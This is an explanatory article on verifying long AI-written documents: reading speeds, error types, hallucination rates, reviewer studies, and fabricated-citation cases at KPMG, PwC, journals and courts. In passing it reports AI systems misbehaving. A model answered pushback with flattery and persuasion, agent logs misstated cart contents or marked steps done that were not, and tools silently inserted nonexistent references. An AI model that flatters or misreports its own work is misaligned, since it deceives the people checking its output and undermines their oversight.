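# Checking long AI-written documents: what readers miss, why errors surface late, and how far version history and diffs help

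## Why long AI output goes unread

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce reports, manuals, contracts and literature reviews that would take a person days or weeks to write. A reviewer, either the person who requested the text or a colleague who received it, then has to decide whether it is fit to use. Reviewers often skim these documents and sometimes pass them on unopened, so mistakes stay in the text until somebody else comes across them. Some of this is carelessness, but much of it is because long documents take so much time to read.

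Take a report of 20,000 words. Language models write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, so the report comes to roughly 27,000 of them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, clocked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second in September 2026. At that speed the text takes a little over eight minutes. On its highest effort setting the model works for about 200 seconds before any of the answer appears, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, which still keeps the whole job under twelve minutes. At the list price of $50 per million output tokens, the words themselves cost about $1.35. (A report that needs research first will take longer and cost more.)

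*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that pace, 20,000 words take 84 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, so one reviewer might finish in 67 minutes while another needs nearly two hours. Training won't make anyone read as fast as the model writes. The same essay gives 800 words a minute as the confirmed ceiling for reading with comprehension, and people reach it only in a laboratory, where words flash up one at a time in the same spot so the eyes don't have to move. Even at that speed, 20,000 words would take 25 minutes to read, about twice as long as the model takes to write them.

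Checking a long report takes far longer than reading it. Suppose the report makes 150 claims that rest on a source, and a reviewer needs five minutes to open each source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. That takes twelve and a half hours. Both numbers are assumptions, but it is hard to find realistic ones that bring the total down to an hour. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* says that in office work generally, double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists "verification asymmetry", meaning that text is easy to produce but hard to check, among the technical limits of handing research work to AI.

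### Skimming, reading and verifying

A colleague who reports having "looked over" a document could mean any of three activities, and they find different things.

Skimming is looking over parts of a text, such as the headings, the first lines of paragraphs, the tables and the conclusion. Reading is taking in every sentence, in order, well enough to follow it. Verifying is comparing a claim with something outside the text, such as the source it cites, the data behind it or a fresh calculation.

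Brysbaert looked in the research for "reading gears", such as the brisk reading people tend to imagine between the first two speeds, and found no evidence for them apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. So a reviewer who gets through 20,000 words in twenty minutes, or 1,000 words a minute, has skimmed, even if it felt like reading. Speed-reading feats don't change this much. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* opens with a champion who finished a new Harry Potter novel in about 47 minutes, at over 4,200 words a minute, and compares that with the 200 to 400 that good college-educated readers usually manage.

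A careful reader can find a contradiction between two chapters, a column that doesn't add up or a conclusion that doesn't follow. But the reader has to look outside the document to find out whether a plausible-looking citation leads to a real article.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure does not verify its output. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed back, the more its replies relied on persuasion, including flattery.

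### Four kinds of error

What a reviewer has to do depends on what has gone wrong. Four kinds of error matter for long documents.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The text contains a source, quotation or fact that does not exist | A memo cites a court ruling that no court ever issued |
| Distortion | The source is real, but the text misreports it | A trial found a benefit in adults under 50, and the report extends it to all adults |
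| Omission | Something the text needs is missing | A clinical note leaves out how long the patient has had the symptom |
| Corruption | An edit damages text that was correct | While shortening a paragraph, the model turns "15 mg" into "50 mg" |

All of these errors except the last, corruption, appear in the concerns Axios reports about AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes automatically and can "omit, misstate or fabricate details". In a Yale School of Medicine study of first-year medical students, the AI-generated notes often left out important details, including how long symptoms had lasted, much like the omission example in the table. Corruption isn't among the concerns because a scribe writes a new note, so there is no correct text for it to damage.

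Fabrication gets most of the publicity, perhaps because it is embarrassing. Axios mentions an AI reporter who lost their job over invented quotations, and *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, in which The New York Times found several more such quotations. Fabrication is also the easiest kind of error to prove once somebody checks, since the source either exists or doesn't.

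Distortion is harder to check because the citation is genuine and the link works, so the reviewer has to read the source closely enough to see that it supports something slightly different. It may also be common. Voronoi, a data graphics site, reports that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases the European Broadcasting Union evaluated, though those tests were done in 2025 on older models.

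An omission leaves nothing on the page to check, so a reviewer can notice it only by already knowing what the report should contain. Someone new to the subject can therefore verify every sentence and still approve a report that is missing something important.

### Why errors remain although models have improved

Models have become much better on most measures, and the best can answer a wide range of questions correctly. When a model lacks the information to answer, it can decline or produce a guess, and in a finished document the guess looks like the text around it.

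Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with factual questions from business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered only in part. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 50% means that it answered 20 of the other 40 wrongly.

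The rate varies widely among leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest at the start of November 2026, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still give more false answers. The firm's overall score is, in effect, right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, so the number of wrong answers can be estimated. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a rate of 11%, which implies roughly 59 right answers and only 4 or 5 wrong. A reviewer would probably prefer missing answers to false ones.

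Progress here has been quick in places. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% in one generation, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September. (The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't prove a relapse. The firm changed its question set in October, taking out questions that had become too easy.)

These numbers measure recall, which is a fair objection to relying on them, because a model writing a report can usually look up what it doesn't know using a search engine and a folder of source files. This helps a good deal. When GPT-5.2 Thinking answered real ChatGPT requests with search switched on, OpenAI found at least one error in 6.2% of its responses, down from 8.8% for the previous version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The figures are a year old, and other AI models did the grading.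 OpenAI also noted that the error rate for single claims is well below the rate for whole responses, because one response contains many claims. This difference matters more as documents get longer.

If a long report makes 150 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the report has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 14%. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that has misunderstood a source will misreport it more than once, so these percentages are rough. But they show how a model can be right nearly all the time and still produce a flawed document more often than not.

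Source files don't remove the problem either. Surge AI's GDP.pdf test grades models' reasoning over long professional documents against detailed criteria. GPT-6 Astra led that test in September, and it met every criterion on 31% of attempts. A missed criterion may be an omission as easily as a wrong figure. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it satisfies every item in the marking scheme. Presumably the firm added that rule because models sometimes produce such work.

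Reviewers used to treat clumsy phrasing and generic filler as hints that a passage had been written without much care, but AI writing has become more polished. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises documents that "read less like AI" and follow the conventions of law, finance or accounting more closely. This helps people who want a usable memo, but it also means that a sentence with an invented figure now reads as smoothly as a correct one. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" and that their makers optimise for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth.

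### Why there is more and more of it

A few years ago, a model wrote a paragraph or a page at a time, and the user saw each piece as it came. Much of the work now goes to agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, using search, files and other software, and deliver the result at the end.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks how large those jobs can be by measuring a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined this as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these are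 software tasks with answers that a grader can check, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to reports and contracts, but the trend is the same for documents. Artificial Analysis already tests models on simulated office projects that span several weeks and thousands of source files, and Feng and Liu describe a system that produces complete research papers for under $15 each.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes METR's picture, arguing that real work is messier than any benchmark. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Office documents are surely closer to Naam's messy work than to METR's tasks. But this doesn't make a reviewer's job easier, because people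 will give agents long jobs whether or not the agents are ready for them, and if Naam is right, more of the output will be wrong. Even by METR's own numbers, a model fails half of the tasks at the limit of its horizon, and someone has to check which ones it failed.

The number of reviewers and the time they have haven't grown to match the volume of AI output. Skipped checks may also go unnoticed. In a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, researchers found that service workers who skipped validating AI-generated content did so mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

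### New documents and revisions

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer starts from scratch. Often they don't, and this makes enough difference that reviewers should establish their starting point before reading.

Everything in a new document needs checking because none of it has been verified yet. A claim on page 60 is as likely to be invented as one on page 2, and any section may also distort or omit information.

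When a model revises a text that somebody has already checked properly, the reader may need to check only the changes. Suppose a model changes 600 words of the 20,000-word report. Reading those words takes two and a half minutes, and if they contain five sourced claims, verifying the claims takes another 25. The total is under half an hour, compared with more than half a day for the full document.

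The baseline is the earlier version that a reviewer compares the revision against, ideally one that somebody has already checked. Version history is a stored sequence of a document's past versions that people can view and restore. A diff is a software-generated comparison of two versions that shows what the edit inserted and deleted.

Checking only the requested changes in a revision saves reading, but it can miss errors elsewhere in the document. If nobody checked the earlier version, its errors carry over, and a diff won't show them because they haven't changed. An edit can also make unchanged text wrong, as when a model corrects a figure in a table but leaves the paragraph that quotes the old total. The model can also introduce errors into text that was correct. If it rewrote the whole document, those errors could be anywhere, including in passages nobody asked it to change.

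Diffs also don't help readers who don't open them. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for programming in which, according to Feng and Liu's summary, the developer never looks at a diff and mostly presses "Accept All". Karpathy meant it for throwaway prototypes. Feng and Liu point out that a buggy prototype wastes an afternoon, while a flawed research claim can mislead a whole field.

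It isn't always obvious whether a reviewer is checking a revision or a new document. A file named "final_v3" suggests a revision, but if versions 1 and 2 are gone or were never checked, the reviewer has to check the whole document as if it were new and spend the twelve hours that requires.

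## What readers miss when they check AI-written text

Few people have half a day to verify a report, though most AI users say they check its output at least sometimes. In experiments, people often judge a wrong answer to be right even when they know it may be wrong.

### How often people check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and asked them, in an open question, whether they check AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do. Only 13% said they always check. A quarter described comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine or the pages the AI had linked to, which is the only one of these habits that clearly counts as verifying. (More people may do this without having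 thought to mention it.)

Figures from workplaces look worse. *AI at Work Isn't Always Helpful* (The Conversation, 2025), by the Melbourne researchers Steven Lockey and Nicole Gillespie, reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who usually checks AI output but skipped it once belongs in both the 75% and the 66%.

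Polls run by companies with something to sell deserve more caution. Resume Now, which makes an AI résumé builder, found that 35% of employed US adults rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026). The training company O'Reilly surveyed 2,000 British workers and found that 24% verify an AI answer before acting on it, according to TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because "review" and "verify" can mean anything from glancing at the text to opening every source.

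In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of employees who used a human resources tool said they never or rarely clicked the sources displayed in its AI answers.

People can also check regularly without being good at it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less improvement in judging its accuracy. One student looked up authoritative sources for data and citations but admitted that "my judgment is not yet that strong".

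These figures are all self-reported, whereas Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks at what users typed. Anthropic used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, marking each of 11 behaviours as present or absent. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", meaning a finished output such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

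Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished if it looks finished. It also says that artifacts may involve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page, or that users may check them elsewhere. Checking elsewhere seems quite likely for documents, since someone who copies a report into Word and goes through the footnotes there leaves no trace in the chat. But Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes anyone who took a report and left. The drops are small and only correlational, so they are weak evidence that a polished appearance discourages checking.

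### When skipping the check is reasonable

Skipping the check can be reasonable. Many of the people who told Kelley and colleagues that they don't check said they use AI for entertainment or for nothing important, and one said they use it "to be quick and that's an extra step". In a poll of 8,316 adults by the AI company Use.AI, 39% said that checking the AI's work took longer than producing their own version, according to TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*. If a mistake in a list of quiz questions would matter less than the time needed to find it, it makes sense to use the list unchecked.

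This defence works only if the person skipping the check knows how the text will be used, and with documents they often don't. In the same poll, 34% said they forward AI-assisted work without checking its contents. The recipient may then use it for something more serious, such as putting notes for an informal meeting into a board paper.

Other respondents said they didn't check because the AI had been right so far, which is a weaker reason. A good record is evidence only to the extent that the person would have noticed errors, and someone who never checks would have missed most of them. Relying on such a record can lead to over-trust, which means believing that a system errs less often than it does and so checking too little.

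### Judging short answers with planted errors

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 participants, most of them in professional jobs, to check GPT-5's responses to 15 questions. The questions were adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, a critical-thinking test that employers use with job applicants. Each response contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants had to say whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error into the conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged.

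The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Model was right | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

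Random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. When the model was wrong, participants caught the error less than half the time on short and long responses, and about half the time on medium ones.

A careful reader could also find these errors without opening a source, because the conclusion didn't fit the reasoning above it. Some participants spotted the mismatch, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But Friedman and colleagues report that participants tended to defer to the conclusion.

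The advantage of medium-length responses is much less certain. The seven wrong responses were spread over three groups, so each group had only two or three on average, and one unusually easy question could account for much of the difference. The intervals for medium and long responses also overlap. "Long" here means at most 150 words, which takes about 40 seconds to read. Longer responses also took more time and effort, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time or fatigue. The experiment doesn't establish that any particular length of report is easiest to check, but it does show that professionals can accept a wrong answer even when the text in front of them contradicts it.

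### Checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) covers work closer to the long jobs that people now give to agents. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and logs its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and used the log to keep track. They found it wordy and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct figure. In another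 task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter summaries of the log. Participants looked at a finished job and decided whether its result was correct. They recognized 39% of the wrong results as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, so the exact ranking may not hold up. The checklist also took the longest, at about nine minutes for each wrong result, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the written summary.

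The third study tested an interface that linked the checklist to the full log. Each participant judged eight results, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary log for the other four. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong result with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher with the new interface, at 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48.

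The averages in the paper imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The detection rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, was therefore 54% both times, so the whole gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct results.

Participants also became more confident in their mistakes. With the new interface, average confidence among those who accepted a wrong result rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for errors that participants caught. Because the study had so few participants, the effect on confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the time saving could be zero.

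Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green tick beside each requirement marked complete may have contributed. They had made the checklists by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a step as done, the participant saw a tick. A reviewer has the same reason to be wary of a quality checklist filled in by the model that wrote the report.

### Review by someone who knows the subject

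Review can still be useful. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI scribes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician reviewing notes on their own patient has a big advantage because they can compare the text with what they remember. Even so, the simulation studies in the survey suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

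Someone reading an AI-written report on an unfamiliar market can't rely on memory like this. One participant in the third agent study said they could check whether certain facts were right, but not whether the model had done a complete search.

### Fluent text and sensible-looking steps

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Researchers studied how people monitor automated aircraft systems long before chatbots existed, and several explanations for missed errors come from that work or related research. None of the experiments in this section used a 20,000-word report, so applying any of these explanations to long AI documents involves some inference.

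The most familiar reason readers miss errors is that they take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates skepticism, verification and reliance, a useful distinction here because readers usually have to doubt a claim before they check it. That doubt can start with an implausible statement, an inconsistency or a clash with what the reader already knows. Polished text may contain none of these, even where it is wrong. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of respondents said they check when the output looks suspicious or contradicts their own knowledge. The researchers warn that this habit can fail when the only errors are hard to spot.

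Such errors get past trained readers of real documents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which non-existent court cases got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, which relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. This doesn't show that fluency was the cause, since the lawyer may not have checked the cases at all. Fluency is a plausible explanation, but it remains unproven without a test that puts the same error into a polished and a clumsy version of one long document and compares how many readers find it in each.

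There is better evidence that people accept a sensible-looking process as proof of a correct result. In the second agent study, half of the participants gave the process as a reason for accepting a wrong result. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Often the steps were logical, and the error was in how the agent had carried one of them out.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports similar results from a study in which people verified AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it or an explanation written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanations made checking faster than the full document alone, but the explanations also led people to rely more on the AI's answers and made them worse at detecting wrong ones. The paper suggests that using the full source may make complicated checks more accurate.

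The same is probably true of long reports, which usually describe how the work was done. A methods section that describes a careful search of five databases makes the findings more believable, whether or not the search went as described. Reading the section more closely won't show whether it did, so the reviewer has to repeat a search or open some of the sources.

### Accountability, workload and fatigue

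People also neglect to validate AI output when they don't expect to have to justify how they checked it. Le and Kunz identify this cause in *When humans stop thinking*, a March 2026 paper on service workers that reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. Axios cited the paper but described the cause less precisely.

In one experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency and approved or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. One wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order when the offer applied only above $50. Some participants read that they had to check everything thoroughly and defend their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check would do and that the posts could go straight to the client. People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency,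 and each extra point on that measure raised the odds of approving a false post by roughly 60% to 75%. Complacency made no clear difference to whether people approved the accurate posts.

The pattern appeared again among 160 retail workers, and years of experience didn't prevent it. A further experiment distinguished complacency from the belief that the AI has superior expertise. Feeling unaccountable was linked to complacency but not to that belief, so people can accept a text without checking it carefully even if they don't think especially highly of the system that wrote it. Such people already know that AI makes mistakes, so warning them may not help much.

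The main analyses use how accountable participants said they felt, rather than which instructions they had received, which makes it harder to establish cause. In these three experiments, the statistical models explain only about 6% to 15% of the variation in complacency. The texts were also short, and participants had the correct information in front of them. A reviewer of a long report has to find that information and is presumably more tempted to skip the check.

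In another of the experiments, participants processed a refund request in which the AI had left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Lack of accountability increased complacency most when the procedure was complicated and participants also had several other urgent tasks.

Le and Kunz tested workload rather than fatigue. A reviewer can be overloaded as soon as they start, while fatigue builds up over hours of reading. None of these experiments followed readers through a document long enough to test whether they are less alert on page 60 than on page 2, though it seems obvious that they would be. The agent studies suggest that when people have too much to check, they often check the parts where they can clearly tell right from wrong, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

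### Rare errors are easier to miss

People may become worse at finding errors when errors are uncommon. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. This low-prevalence effect worries people who run airport baggage checks and cancer screening. After hundreds of harmless bags, a screener expects the next one to be harmless too.

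Errors in AI text are often rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. It describes such rates as low enough to escape attention one item at a time, although the errors add up when people use the tools heavily. If 1% of a report's claims are wrong and each claim takes five minutes to verify, a reviewer would work for more than eight hours, on average, between one error and the next.

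In the experiments on checking, errors were common and participants knew they were supposed to find them. About half of the responses that Friedman and colleagues showed to participants were wrong, as were half of the results in the third agent study. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, a detection rate of 54% is too high an estimate for an ordinary working document, where errors are rarer. This is an inference from visual search, and verifying a citation is slower and more deliberate than scanning an X-ray image. But if it is right, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as better models make fewer of them.

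## Why errors are found late, and who finds them

When a programmer breaks something, an automated test often fails within minutes and shows roughly where the fault is. Prose has no equivalent test, so an invented statistic on page 40 of a report stays there until someone happens to check it.

An escaped error is one that is still in the text when its author hands it over or publishes it. The discovery delay is the time between an error entering a text and someone noticing it. This delay can last a few weeks or well over a year, and the person who notices the error often had no part in the work.

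### Drafting and sign-off

An error is easiest to catch soon after it appears, while the writer has the sources open and nothing else depends on the passage. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that the longer a check is delayed, the harder it is to trace where a claim came from.

In failed runs, AI agents often miss chances to correct the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. The error behind the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often agents correct themselves, and its analysis was done by an AI model. A reviewer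 who receives only the finished report never sees the evidence in the log.

People also put off checks. One author told Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn research, that AI tools had introduced false references each time they refined a draft. The author deleted some and kept others "to verify later", in case they were real but hard to find. The author then submitted the wrong version, and neither the reviewers nor the journal noticed the false references before publication.

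A second reader might catch what the author missed. Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare applications of AI at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting, and the tool silently added a source that didn't exist. The journal asked about the reference a few weeks after he submitted the paper (Bove, 2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*). By then the fake reference had passed several layers of peer review, and only one editor spotted it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

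Peer reviewers mostly judge whether the methods and arguments are sound, and Topaz thinks it unreasonable to expect them to verify every reference. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026). Nobody opens the source if the author and the reviewers each rely on the other to check it.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all make this assumption. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. It found at least 100 fake citations across 51 of them, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper.

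Even when somebody says they checked the references, that check may not cover the final text. Earlier this year the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got an alert that a dentistry paper had cited their work, but didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of one of Cabanac's preprints, but the journal was wrong and the identifier didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dentistry paper told Naddaf and Quill (*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026) that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. The corrupted reference was introduced during drafting. Cabanac reported it in January, and the journal corrected the paper in March.

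### The KPMG report

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025 (the most specific date available is 28 October, from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563*, 2026). The report described how companies and public bodies in different countries were using AI agents to serve customers.

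Over the following months, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered it and repeated some of its claims, and chatbots cited it in their answers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* traces this reuse. A journalist or chatbot user who read a claim there was one step further from its original source and had KPMG's name as a reason to believe it.

Anyone who followed the footnotes could have seen that something was wrong. KPMG wrote that the Japanese railway company JR East was using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but the source it appeared to cite was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. Another clue needed no footnote. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while a different KPMG report from the same month put the figure at 71%. (GPTZero allows that there may be an innocent explanation for this one.)

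GPTZero published its findings on 12 June 2026. Only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report accurately cited real sources. Another 28 cited a real source but gave it a reworded title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. KPMG withdrew the report the same day, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*. The errors had been public for 227 days. The exact time they took to discover is slightly uncertain because they entered the text before publication and GPTZero noticed them before announcing them.

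GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and its article ends by inviting readers to try its citation checker. The company says the checker flags any citation it can't verify online, which produces false alarms. A lenient reader might consider some of the 28 altered citations merely sloppy.

But GPTZero isn't the only source for the main finding. The Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. The Indian Express's *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. Staff at any of these organisations could have spotted the mistakes on the day of publication,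 but they had no particular reason to read the report.

GPTZero also checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims they were cited for. Twelve did, seven did in part, and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, so a reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have approved the other four.

KPMG said it expects its people to validate content and verify sources. GPTZero suspects nobody did so here. The AI Incident Database lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

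Reports from PwC, another of the four firms, went unchallenged for longer. Kundu, in *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*, describes at least four reports with fabricated citations and fake footnotes that PwC Middle East issued between 2024 and 2026. GPTZero exposed them after the KPMG withdrawal, so any errors in a 2024 report had been public for at least a year and a half. A reader who looked closely at the link in one footnote could have seen the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which shows that somebody had copied the link from ChatGPT.

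### The Lancet audit

After finding the fake reference in their own paper, Topaz looked for others. The Lancet published the results on 7 May 2026 as a research letter, *Fabricated citations*, by Topaz and four colleagues. They examined 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team used software to check references in biomedical papers. A reference often includes an identifier, a code that leads to a database record. The software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the details given in the paper. When they didn't match, the software applied filters to remove likely false alarms and then searched four databases for the cited work. The team counted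 a reference error if the work appeared under a different identifier, and a fabrication if it appeared in none of the databases.

The papers contained 126 million references, of which the team could verify 97.1 million. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026.

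The audit couldn't establish what caused the rise, but AI writing tools are the obvious explanation. Papers in this field take roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have started appearing in large numbers around mid-2024, when the steepest rise began. Paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor research papers) and changes in which journals the archive covers may also have contributed.

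The count could be too high or too low. The software had a precision of 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated would not have been fabricated. The team didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed, and it left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, says that the letter gives too few details of its methods.

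At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). They had acted on about 45. The publishers may not have known about most of the others, many of which were only months old, but readers of those papers still had no warning.

Other researchers had already cited some of the fake references in later papers and in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies and inform clinical guidelines. A doctor who follows a guideline is several documents away from the nonexistent study and would have to work back through all of them to discover the problem.

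Opinions differ on what journals should do about papers with hallucinated references. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any such paper, partly because this might make authors check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper when the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but would generally correct a paper with one or two incidental ones. They may be central in one article, where 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

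### Courts and newsrooms

Courts should find errors faster than journals do, because the opposing side benefits from exposing them, but only if someone on that side reads the citations. In the case mentioned earlier, a trial court relied on non-existent rulings, and the error lasted until the appeal. The Irish Times reported that, in the same week KPMG withdrew its report, a Mississippi judge paused a case after it emerged that lawyers on both sides had used AI to prepare filings. Lawyers who haven't checked their own filings may not check their opponents' filings thoroughly either.

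Courts are finding more of these errors. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin has catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content, Bove reports. When Charlotin began, about a year before May 2026, two or three new cases appeared a month, and by that May there were around five a day. Some of the increase may come from judges and lawyers checking more often, so it doesn't measure how quickly errors are increasing.

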